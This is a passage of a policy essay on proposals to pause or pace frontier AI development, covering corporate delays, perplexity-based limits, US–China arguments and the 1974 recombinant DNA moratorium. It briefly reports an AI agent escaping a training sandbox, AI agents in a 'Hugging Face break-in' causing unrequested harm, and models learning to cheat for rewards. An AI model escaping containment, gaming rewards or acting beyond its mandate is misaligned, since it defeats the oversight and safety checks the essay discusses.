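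Häggström is right that 14 days means little at present, but a waiting period becomes more restrictive as development speeds up. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year in which each model helped to build the next, and a 90-day wait would allow four. The 14-day wait would therefore start to matter only if new generations arrived every few weeks, while the 90-day wait could slow a company that produced one every few months. Either rule also needs somebody to decide which models count, because a company could otherwise present a big advance as a series of small ones.

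Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. A LessWrong user called RogerDearnaley argued the opposite in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). In his example, Anthropic's leaders give AI an 80% chance of going well if they build it quickly and 60% if another company does, so stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The arithmetic is right, but the leaders of every company could believe this about themselves, in which case none of them would slow down.

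In one larger concession, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He would extend the delay if safety progress by January did not satisfy him, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% that day. Other news may have moved the price, but the delay does not seem to have alarmed investors.

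Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Nobody outside the company can tell from the announcement, but embedded evaluators could if they saw how the company used its compute.

### A pause that starts with a failed test

Two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI designed a conditional pause three years earlier. In September 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, described how a dangerous result at one company could stop work at the others. Unlike the six-month pause in that year's open letter, theirs would begin only when a model failed a test. It has five steps:

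1. **Evaluate.** Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or developing biological weapons.
2. **Pause.** If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and others like it. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. **Notify.** Other developers learn of the failure from the company, a public announcement or a third party such as a shared auditor. They then pause their work on similar models.
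4. **Analyse.** The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. **Resume.** Developers restart the paused work only when they have met certain safety thresholds.

In the weakest version, companies pause voluntarily and only public pressure holds them to it. They could instead sign an agreement, or all use the same auditor and promise to stop if any model failed the auditor's tests. In the strongest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

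Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is easy to support while "sufficiently" is undefined, and Alaga and Schuett leave the threshold open. They also leave open how similar another company's model must be before that company has to pause too. A company that was behind would want a broad definition of "similar" when the leader's model failed a test, and a narrow one when its own model failed.

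In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, an isolated environment for running models. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". If the escape had counted as a failed test under the 2023 scheme, OpenAI's competitors would have had to pause similar work too, so OpenAI would not have borne the competitive disadvantage alone.

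A joint pause might be illegal, because antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Alaga and Schuett suggest that notifying companies through a third party could avoid some of the legal difficulty. Amodei says that some of the most useful coordination would need government support. Altman, however, said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

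Altman is right about safeguards that a company can adopt alone. An agreement between competitors not to train models above a certain level is legally much riskier. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would avoid that risk, because the companies would not need to make an agreement. This is another reason to want legislation, in addition to Karpf's.

### OpenAI's yardstick

Any limit on capabilities needs a way to tell when a model has reached it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, measured after pretraining and before the later stages of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a huge body of data.

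Suppose a model predicts two word fragments and gives the correct ones probabilities of 80% and 20%. The loss on each is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which is 0.22 for the first and 1.61 for the second, for an average of 0.92. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, or 2.5, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely fragments. A better model would give the correct fragments higher probabilities and have a lower perplexity.

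GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's main test was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, where perplexity is about 2, meaning that predicting each fragment is on average as uncertain as choosing between two equally likely options.

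OpenAI's models may get there soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months, rather than nearly three years at the old one.

Pachocki wants developers to commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a definite milestone in monitoring AI, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

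A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute ceiling, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same compute. Algorithms that improve a model's predictions also lower its perplexity, so the perplexity limit would still apply, whether humans or AI agents had done the research.

Altman and Brockman backed the idea on 30 November. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and loosen them as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Karpf's complaint applies too. As The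 Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) pointed out, each company would assess its own work, using its own private code as the test.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model by rewarding good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's own index of overall capability:

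| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, so a limit set at 0.89 would have stopped it and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could shift its score by changing how it trains or tests the model. His third is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. This concern is worth taking seriously partly because a model rewarded for results can learn to get them by cheating.

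Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because the companies test on different code and cut text into fragments of different sizes. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more fragments per word than OpenAI. If two models each have a total loss of 6.9 on the same passage, and one splits it into 10 fragments and the other into 15, their average losses are 0.69 and 0.46. They predicted the passage equally well, but a limit that forbade average losses below 0.5 would allow only the first. Companies could fix this by measuring the average loss per character on a shared text, if someone kept that text out of everyone's training data.

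A perplexity cap might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, so a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies, especially if they moved all their effort into the later stages of training. But if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, halving it would bring back about last year's pace. That is close to what Amodei is asking for, though it would be a failure for anyone who wants a halt.

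Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and have evaluators inside the companies check them. The combination would be harder for companies to game than a single score, but also harder for legislators to turn into a limit.

### Amodei on a global pause

In Part 2 Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He said that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

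Six days later, on 6 December, he posted that the American industry should pause only as part of a global pause that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He gave this very low odds but said "we should try", and that a pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety.

The two statements can be reconciled because he now objects mainly to a pause that leaves China free to continue. If China really did pause too, the United States would not be handing it the lead, so his first reason would mostly disappear. The delay to AI's benefits would remain, and he still considers a global slowdown more realistic than a pause. But he would not want to try for a pause if he thought every pause undesirable.

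## The case against a pause

Amodei would accept a pause if China joined it. Many opponents would object even then, because they think any pause would lead to more deaths, cause a sudden jump in AI capability later, or give governments too much power. The Trump administration's main objection, that slowing down would give China the lead, is closer to Amodei's.

### Losing the lead

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the administration's AI talks with Beijing, said in September 2026 that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). A week later, Curi and Caputo reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had flatly rejected the industry's calls to slow down, citing the race with China.

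President Trump made the same case more forcefully. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Two weeks later he promised never to "stifle" AI and, the same day, announced that he and a group of AI company leaders had signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026).

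Trump softened his tone in November but still opposed slowing down. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, so long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He wrongly said China had no such restrictions; it has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. On 19 November he told a summit in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

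Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and he explains the danger better than the White House does. He argues that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if those projects got lucky, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

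The risk of being overtaken is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, though that country might be able to pause for somewhat longer than its lead without losing it. In a model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower that starts six months behind needs twelve months to overtake a leader that has stopped. Most of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's advances spreading to it, so it slows down when there is less to copy. The twelve-month figure is an assumption of the model rather than a finding, but the mechanism is plausible.

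In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, questions what an AI lead consists of, since a country can have the best model and still lack the factories, minerals and engineers to turn it into drones. He adds that an overwhelming American lead could tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan or American AI projects before it lost the chance. He also accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey China. That is a little unfair, because Amodei's argument covers both cases. But the objection does work against anyone who thinks a Chinese lead is worse than losing control, since it matters much less whose system it is if nobody can control it.

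Leads in AI may also be too short to justify much risk. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that it makes no sense to sacrifice safety permanently for such brief advantages. Abiri was arguing against deregulation, not for a pause, and his evidence also supports the case against a pause, because a short lead leaves less time to slow down alone.

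None of this counts against a pause that China actually observes. The administration already accepts that the two countries share some risks. In November Bessent said they would exchange methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These measures fall far short of a pause, but the US government would have no use for the channel if it believed China's AI could never threaten Americans by accident.

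### What a year's delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did as much as anyone to make the danger of superintelligence a respectable subject. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today is going to die of something, and a sufficiently capable AI might prevent many of those deaths, but it would come too late for people who die during a pause.

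A single medical advance gives a sense of the trade. Suppose that:

- AI would produce a treatment that prevents half of all cancer deaths, saving about 5 million lives a year.
- A one-year pause delays the treatment by a full year.
- An AI catastrophe would kill everyone alive, about 8.3 billion people.
- Every life counts equally, and people who are not yet born count for nothing.

The delay then leads to 5 million deaths. That is 0.06% of the world's 8.3 billion people, so the expected number of lives saved by the pause equals the number lost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points. Cutting the chance from 10% to 9.94%, for example, would be enough.

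Two of these assumptions favor the opponents of a pause. Researchers could keep using existing models during a pause, and even MIRI's draft treaty leaves AI work on drug discovery legal, so the treatment might arrive less than a year late. Ignoring future generations also leaves out most of what an extinction would destroy.

Opponents can reply that one cancer treatment is far too modest an estimate of the benefit. About 62 million people die each year, so if superintelligence would end death from every cause, the break-even point rises to 0.75 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, a year of safety research would have to remove about a thirteenth of it, which is a substantial reduction.

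The best length for a pause then depends almost entirely on how productive the research is. If the research doesn't reduce the risk, even a one-year pause is too long. If the risk starts at 20% and each year of research removes a tenth of what remains, the first year lowers it by two percentage points, and waiting stays worthwhile until the risk falls to about 7.5%, which takes around nine years.

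Bostrom's models, which also account for quality of life and a preference for benefits sooner rather than later, suggest that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. But for many parameter settings, he favours moving quickly to the relevant capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. His paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is therefore an argument against long or early pauses, not all pauses. In a forum post of the paper, he adds that it leaves out important factors, including the value of reducing existential risk for its own sake. Häggström, who is 58 and doubts he will reach 65, was unmoved and calls speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

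A pause would also cost money. The investor Michael Burry thinks Trump opposes a slowdown because AI construction is all that is supporting the American economy, according to *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Burry is a well-known AI sceptic, so he means this as a criticism. Still, a recession would hurt millions of people who have no stake in AI. A limit on training would do much less damage than a limit on making chips, because data centres could go on serving customers with existing models.

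### Hardware overhang

If a pause stops training but leaves the chip factories running, computing power accumulates. When the pause ends, developers could use all of it at once and make a sudden leap instead of advancing in smaller steps. OpenAI made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, suggesting that reaching powerful AI sooner would mean a slower takeoff because there would be less of a "compute overhang".

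Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. If sales had always grown at that rate and no chips wore out, the total stock of computing power would also grow 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms would add to this growth by making each chip about three times as effective every year, at the rate Scher and colleagues use. The table sets the world's computing power at the start of a pause to 1.

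| Chip production during the pause | Chips only, one year | Chips only, two years | With better algorithms, one year | With better algorithms, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 56 |
| Stays at its starting rate | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 25 |
| Stops | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

After a one-year pause, the extra chips alone would allow a 2.5-fold jump. After two years, extra chips and better algorithms together would allow a 56-fold jump, nearly as large as the increase in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Capping chips would cut that to ninefold. To prevent the rest, governments would also have to restrict research on algorithms, which is why the MIRI draft does so.

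Developers would have this computing power even without a pause, but they would already have used it. The harm comes from using it suddenly, without a chance to learn from the models in between. Opponents are right to worry about a pause that expires on a fixed date. A limit that rises in steps, as Finke assumes, would avoid most of the problem without closing any chip factories, but only if governments kept control of the steps while companies held billions of dollars' worth of idle hardware.

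### Safety research needs something to study

Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter was that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a related argument that year in her essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She thought alignment researchers make progress by experimenting on the most capable models, so freezing the models would also slow the research the pause was supposed to help.

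*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) puts this into a formula. During a pause nobody builds anything more dangerous, but the models that already exist still carry some risk, *w*, each month. Safety knowledge grows at a monthly rate *m*, which depends on how capable the current models are and on how much of the laboratory's effort goes into safety. A pause of *δ* months then adds

*w* × (1 − e^(−*mδ*)) / *m*

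to the total risk while it lasts, and lowers the risk of everything that comes afterwards. If *m* is zero, the pause adds *wδ* and lowers nothing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that existing models carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each month and further development carries a total chance of 20%. A twelve-month pause with no safety progress adds about 1.2 percentage points of risk. If research cuts the monthly risk by about 5% each month, the pause adds only 0.9 points. If the risk from further development shrinks in the same proportion, it falls from 20% to under 12%.

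The objection amounts to a claim that *m* is small. That was reasonable in 2023, but today's models misbehave often enough to give researchers plenty to study. Belrose's point will become relevant again if a pause lasts long enough for researchers to learn all they can from today's models. Nobody knows how long that would take, but one year seems unlikely to be enough because so much misbehaviour is still unexplained.

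*m* also depends on what companies do with the time. A company that stopped training and moved its researchers to product development would gain very little safety from a pause. None of the proposals guarantees that companies would put the freed-up effort into alignment, although the Sanders bill and Amodei's proposed law would give them a reason to do so by making that work a condition of continuing.

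### Who gets the power

Somebody would have to enforce a pause, and the MIRI draft would give governments sweeping powers over chips, data centres and research to do so. Governments could use those powers against critics or commercial rivals, and might be slow to give them up.

Other opponents worry more about what regulation would do to companies. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulation that would hurt start-ups. He has also portrayed the alarm about AI as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Trump seems to believe instead that regulation would hurt the industry's leaders. ABC News quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Strict rules might ruin the leading companies or protect them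 from competition, but the same rules are unlikely to do both.

Whether a pause would protect the leading AI companies or help smaller ones catch up depends largely on where the limit is set. MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below what the leading companies have already used. They could keep selling models that no newcomer would be allowed to match, so Sacks's complaint would be a serious one. If the limit were set at the current frontier, the leaders would have to stop while smaller companies caught up, and the market would become more competitive for as long as the pause lasted. MIRI has a reason to prefer the low ceiling, since it wants a margin for better algorithms, but that ceiling would also protect incumbents.

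Supporters of a halt also answer that power is concentrating even without one. Only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models, and whoever controlled a working superintelligence would have more power than any inspector. This is a good reply to people who think superintelligence is coming soon, but it does little to reassure someone who thinks it is decades away and that inspections would start next year.

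### Doubts about the danger

Jensen Huang, who co-founded the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the risks of AI overblown, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has also played them down. Bessent complained of "alarmism" in October but granted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to election season.

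Much of this debate is about motives. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and Anthropic might gain from rules it helped to write, but neither fact establishes whether the models are dangerous.

Amodei raised a more substantial doubt in an essay earlier in 2026. He wrote that people who think doom is inevitable mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. The argument is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so a capable AI will seek power. Amodei replied that this assumes an AI that relentlessly pursues one narrow goal, whereas his company's researchers find models to be much messier. For example, an AI asked to write software may realise that taking over the world would help and still just write the software.

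That is a good reason not to be certain of catastrophe, but it does not justify ignoring the risk, and Amodei does not claim that it does. The Hugging Face break-in also makes it hard to argue that AI agents will never do harm that nobody asked for, though it does not show whether more capable agents would try to seize power or be able to.

A firm sceptic can still reject a pause consistently. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand, and thinks a year's pause would halve it, expects the pause to reduce the risk by 0.05 percentage points, less than the 0.06 needed to justify it in the cancer example. But one in a thousand is a very confident estimate for a technology that keeps surprising its developers. Anyone who puts the risk at even 1% and expects the pause to do some good should find the delay justified in that example, provided that other countries stop too.

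### Where the three positions part

Supporters of a halt, supporters of pacing and opponents of both disagree about values and about four questions that evidence can help answer.

- **Whether restraint can hold.** A halt asks researchers and companies to leave a promising technology alone for years, pacing asks them to wait for months at a time, and opponents expect competition to defeat both.
- **Whether anyone would see a breach.** MIRI thinks inspectors could find large clusters of chips, Amodei doubts that democracies could verify an ambitious deal with China, and many opponents assume that a determined cheat would escape notice.
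- **Whether members could manage the states that stay outside.** MIRI would use sanctions and, in the last resort, force, Amodei would keep democracies ahead of their rivals, and opponents expect outsiders to take the lead.
- **Whether China would join.** MIRI thinks China has the same interest in survival as everyone else, Amodei gives a global pause very low odds but would try for one, and the Trump administration is talking to Beijing while planning to win.

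## How the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 was made and kept

Supporters of an AI pause often cite the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 as evidence that researchers can hold back. In July of that year, eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. No law required scientists to comply, but by most accounts they all did. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced most of it with safety rules.

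### Cutting and joining DNA

DNA consists of two strands of chemical letters, A, T, G and C, in which A always sits opposite T and G opposite C. Bacteria defend themselves against viruses with enzymes that cut foreign DNA at particular sequences. One such enzyme, EcoRI, cuts the two strands at points four letters apart, leaving each piece with a short single-stranded tail. The tails all match, so a piece of frog DNA cut with EcoRI will stick to a piece of bacterial DNA cut the same way, and a second enzyme, ligase, seals the join.

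The joined DNA then needs a living cell to copy it. Many bacteria carry plasmids, small rings of DNA separate from the chromosome, which can copy themselves inside the cell. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid as a carrier. Cohen, in *The Manipulation of Genes*, describes the method:

1. Cut open a plasmid that carries a gene for antibiotic resistance, and let the foreign DNA join it at the cut.
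2. Treat bacteria with calcium chloride so that the plasmid can get inside. Only about one cell in a million takes it up.
3. Add the antibiotic. The other cells die, and each survivor grows into a colony whose members all carry the new DNA.

The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, which grows quickly and which biologists already knew well. It also lives in the human gut.

### An experiment that Berg put off

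Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli* so that the bacteria would copy them for her to study. In June 1971 she described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object.

Pollack feared that bacteria carrying genes from the virus SV40 might colonise somebody's gut, multiply there and spread from person to person. They might also pass the genes to other bacteria. An escape was easy to imagine, because many biologists still moved cultures by sucking them into a glass pipette, with a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths. Some early polio vaccine had contained SV40, and the available information on several million recipients suggested no change in their cancer rates,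 but this gave only limited reassurance about a gut bacterium that might copy the virus's genes indefinitely. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), quotes Pollack calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted other scientists and had suspended the work by the winter of 1971. His laboratory had already joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid in a test tube, but nobody there put the hybrid into a living cell. Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Mertz found a much easier way to make the hybrids in 1972, using EcoRI, and then destroyed them in a steriliser. Berg later had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All had been exposed to the virus, though none had fallen ill.

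Berg's group lost its lead by stopping alone. Cohen, who worked down the hallway, and Boyer avoided tumour viruses and went ahead with plasmids. In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, joined them to clone frog DNA in *E. coli*. Berg learned of it only afterwards and, Yi reports, was quite upset. What happened at Stanford fits fairly well with Favaro and Clark's warning that a lone pause would change who was in the lead.

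Not every biologist thought the risks justified much delay. At a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, also at Asilomar, Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the experiments. The participants found no evidence that any known virus caused human cancer, and at least one worried virologist left feeling calmer.

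### From a show of hands to a moratorium

In June 1973 Boyer told the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, in New Hampshire, that he and Cohen had spliced together two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics, though Cohen had reportedly made him promise to keep quiet about it. Someone in the audience called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers from Cambridge asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards.

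The discussion took about half an hour on the last morning, when some participants had already left. A majority voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In their draft, Singer and Soll (1973) warned that the new methods could create viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked for a committee to study the problem. They did not ask anyone to stop work. *Science* published the final letter that September.

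The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee, and he invited six others to a one-day meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments. No plasmid expert was there. Cohen, who had reportedly asked to join and been refused, heard about the meeting the next day and worried that the restrictions would fall on his own field. He threatened to write a rival letter, so Berg invited him to sign the committee's. Boyer also signed, as did two more Stanford scientists.

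That quarrel probably made the moratorium stronger. The eleven signatories now included the people best placed to do the forbidden experiments. They released Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), usually called the Berg letter, at a press conference on 18 July, and *Science* printed it on 26 July. It asked scientists throughout the world to join the signatories in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment:

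- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strain lacked, or that combined resistances to useful antibiotics in a way not already found in nature.
- **Type 2:** linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The signatories asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plans for a third type of experiment, joining animal DNA to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria. Many animal cells contain stretches of DNA that resemble parts of tumour viruses, so a researcher might clone something dangerous without knowing it.

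The signatories also asked the director of the NIH to consider setting up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, develop ways to stop recombinant molecules from spreading, and write guidelines. They wanted an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because there were few data.

The deferral would last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. This condition was loose by the standards of the treaties Finke grades, but scientists could expect a decision within months because they had been promised an early meeting.

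### What biologists could still do

Most molecular biology continued during the moratorium. Researchers could still grow SV40, cut up its DNA and map its genes. They could also clone frog or fruit-fly genes if they judged it wise, and splice bacterial genes that added no new toxin or resistance. The closest AI equivalent would be a ban on training models for a few dangerous tasks, which is much milder than MIRI's ceiling on compute.

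The letter did not restrict commercial plans either. In November 1974, while the moratorium was in force, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques of recombinant DNA work. Cohen and Boyer, later the patent's legal inventors, had both signed the letter. They broke no promise, but the timing made it harder to believe that nobody was getting ahead during the pause.

### Did everyone comply?

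Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that the moratorium was "universally observed" despite widespread dismay among scientists. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same words. Berg organised the moratorium, so he was hardly neutral, and the letter calling for it provided for no inspections or register of experiments. The main evidence for the claim is therefore that no breach is known.

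That is reasonably good evidence in this case. A biologist who did a forbidden experiment would have gained little by hiding it, because the reward went to whoever published first. Rivals who had given up the same experiment would have had good reason to complain. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a model while keeping its training methods secret. The evidence is also weaker for secret military work, where nobody would expect to publish.

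At least one scientist stopped work already under way. In August 1974, Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum in which he pledged to stop his Type 1 experiments and not to start any of Type 2. He also argued for tighter restrictions in some areas.

It is uncertain how many laboratories could have defied the request. The Berg letter mentions "several groups" that were planning to make recombinant DNA from new sources. Cohen wrote that several laboratories had already used the plasmid method, and EcoRI made it easy for others to learn. Those that could have defied the request included Charles Weissmann's institute in Zürich and Ken Murray's group in Edinburgh, which had already put mammalian DNA into a virus that infects bacteria. Companies such as Merck and General Electric also employed biologists who might have tried such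 experiments.

Scientists had several reasons not to defy the moratorium. The leading people in the field had signed the recommendations and had prepared their colleagues beforehand. Daniel Nathans, who signed, described the recommendations at a workshop in Belgium in May 1974 and met with general agreement. David Baltimore did the same at Cold Spring Harbor soon afterwards. A newcomer might also have needed a signatory's help, since Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme EcoRI.

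Scientists also had a financial reason to observe the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* notes that the NIH was the main funder of this research in the United States, and few academics would want to anger it. The French government's research agency went further in the summer of 1974 and imposed a moratorium along American lines when it reviewed grants, so the pause was no longer entirely voluntary for scientists who depended on those grants.

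Journals probably helped, though less directly. *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* all printed the letter, and a scientist who broke the moratorium would have wanted to publish in journals like these. Their editors might have accepted the paper, but the scientist would still have had to explain the experiment to everyone who had waited.

The moratorium may have held mainly because it was short. It lasted 216 days, from publication in *Science* to the last day of the Asilomar conference. Anyone who broke it could gain a lead of a few months at most, and scientists who complied had plenty of other experiments to do. Large profits were also still some way off. Boyer helped found Genentech to commercialise the technology in 1976.

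An earlier agreement in the same field had worked less well. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had found hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus that could reproduce by themselves. He was reluctant to share them unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. Watson, who had recently become director of Cold Spring Harbor, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. The NIH eventually made outside scientists sign a memorandum of understanding, but Fredrickson records that a number of them failed to live up to it. Those scientists could gain from using the viruses straight away, and their colleagues would have found it hard to see whether they took precautions. A promise not to do an experiment at all is easier to check, at least once somebody publishes.

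### Britain and the rest of Europe

On 27 July, the day after *Science* printed the letter, Britain set up a working party under Eric Ashby, a former vice-chancellor of Cambridge. The working party reported in January 1975 and was optimistic that scientists could control the hazards with suitable containment. Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge molecular biologist and one of its members, kept Berg informed of its progress.

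Other British scientists were less impressed. Ephraim Anderson, who ran a public health laboratory in London and had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, read the letter in *Nature*. Because the printers had dropped a word, he thought the Americans wanted to ban research he had done for years. He wrote to the journal that he wished they had put their case "less pompously".

Some scientists in continental Europe suspected a trick. Weissmann recalled a colleague complaining that the Americans had set up a "closed shop". They had some interesting first results, the colleague said, and would probably go on exploring them while a moratorium kept everyone else out. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) found that members of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) feared falling further behind the United States. A Chinese laboratory might have a similar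 suspicion about an American proposal to freeze AI at today's level.

The Europeans joined in anyway, partly because Berg gave them a share in the decisions. He told EMBO's leaders that non-Americans had to help write the recommendations, and he brought Brenner onto the organising committee. European governments paid about $6,000 towards EMBO's travel to California. By July 1975 West Germany, France, Sweden and Switzerland had set up national committees or were considering them, while Italy, Austria, Denmark and Norway had no plans for them yet.

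### Four days at Asilomar

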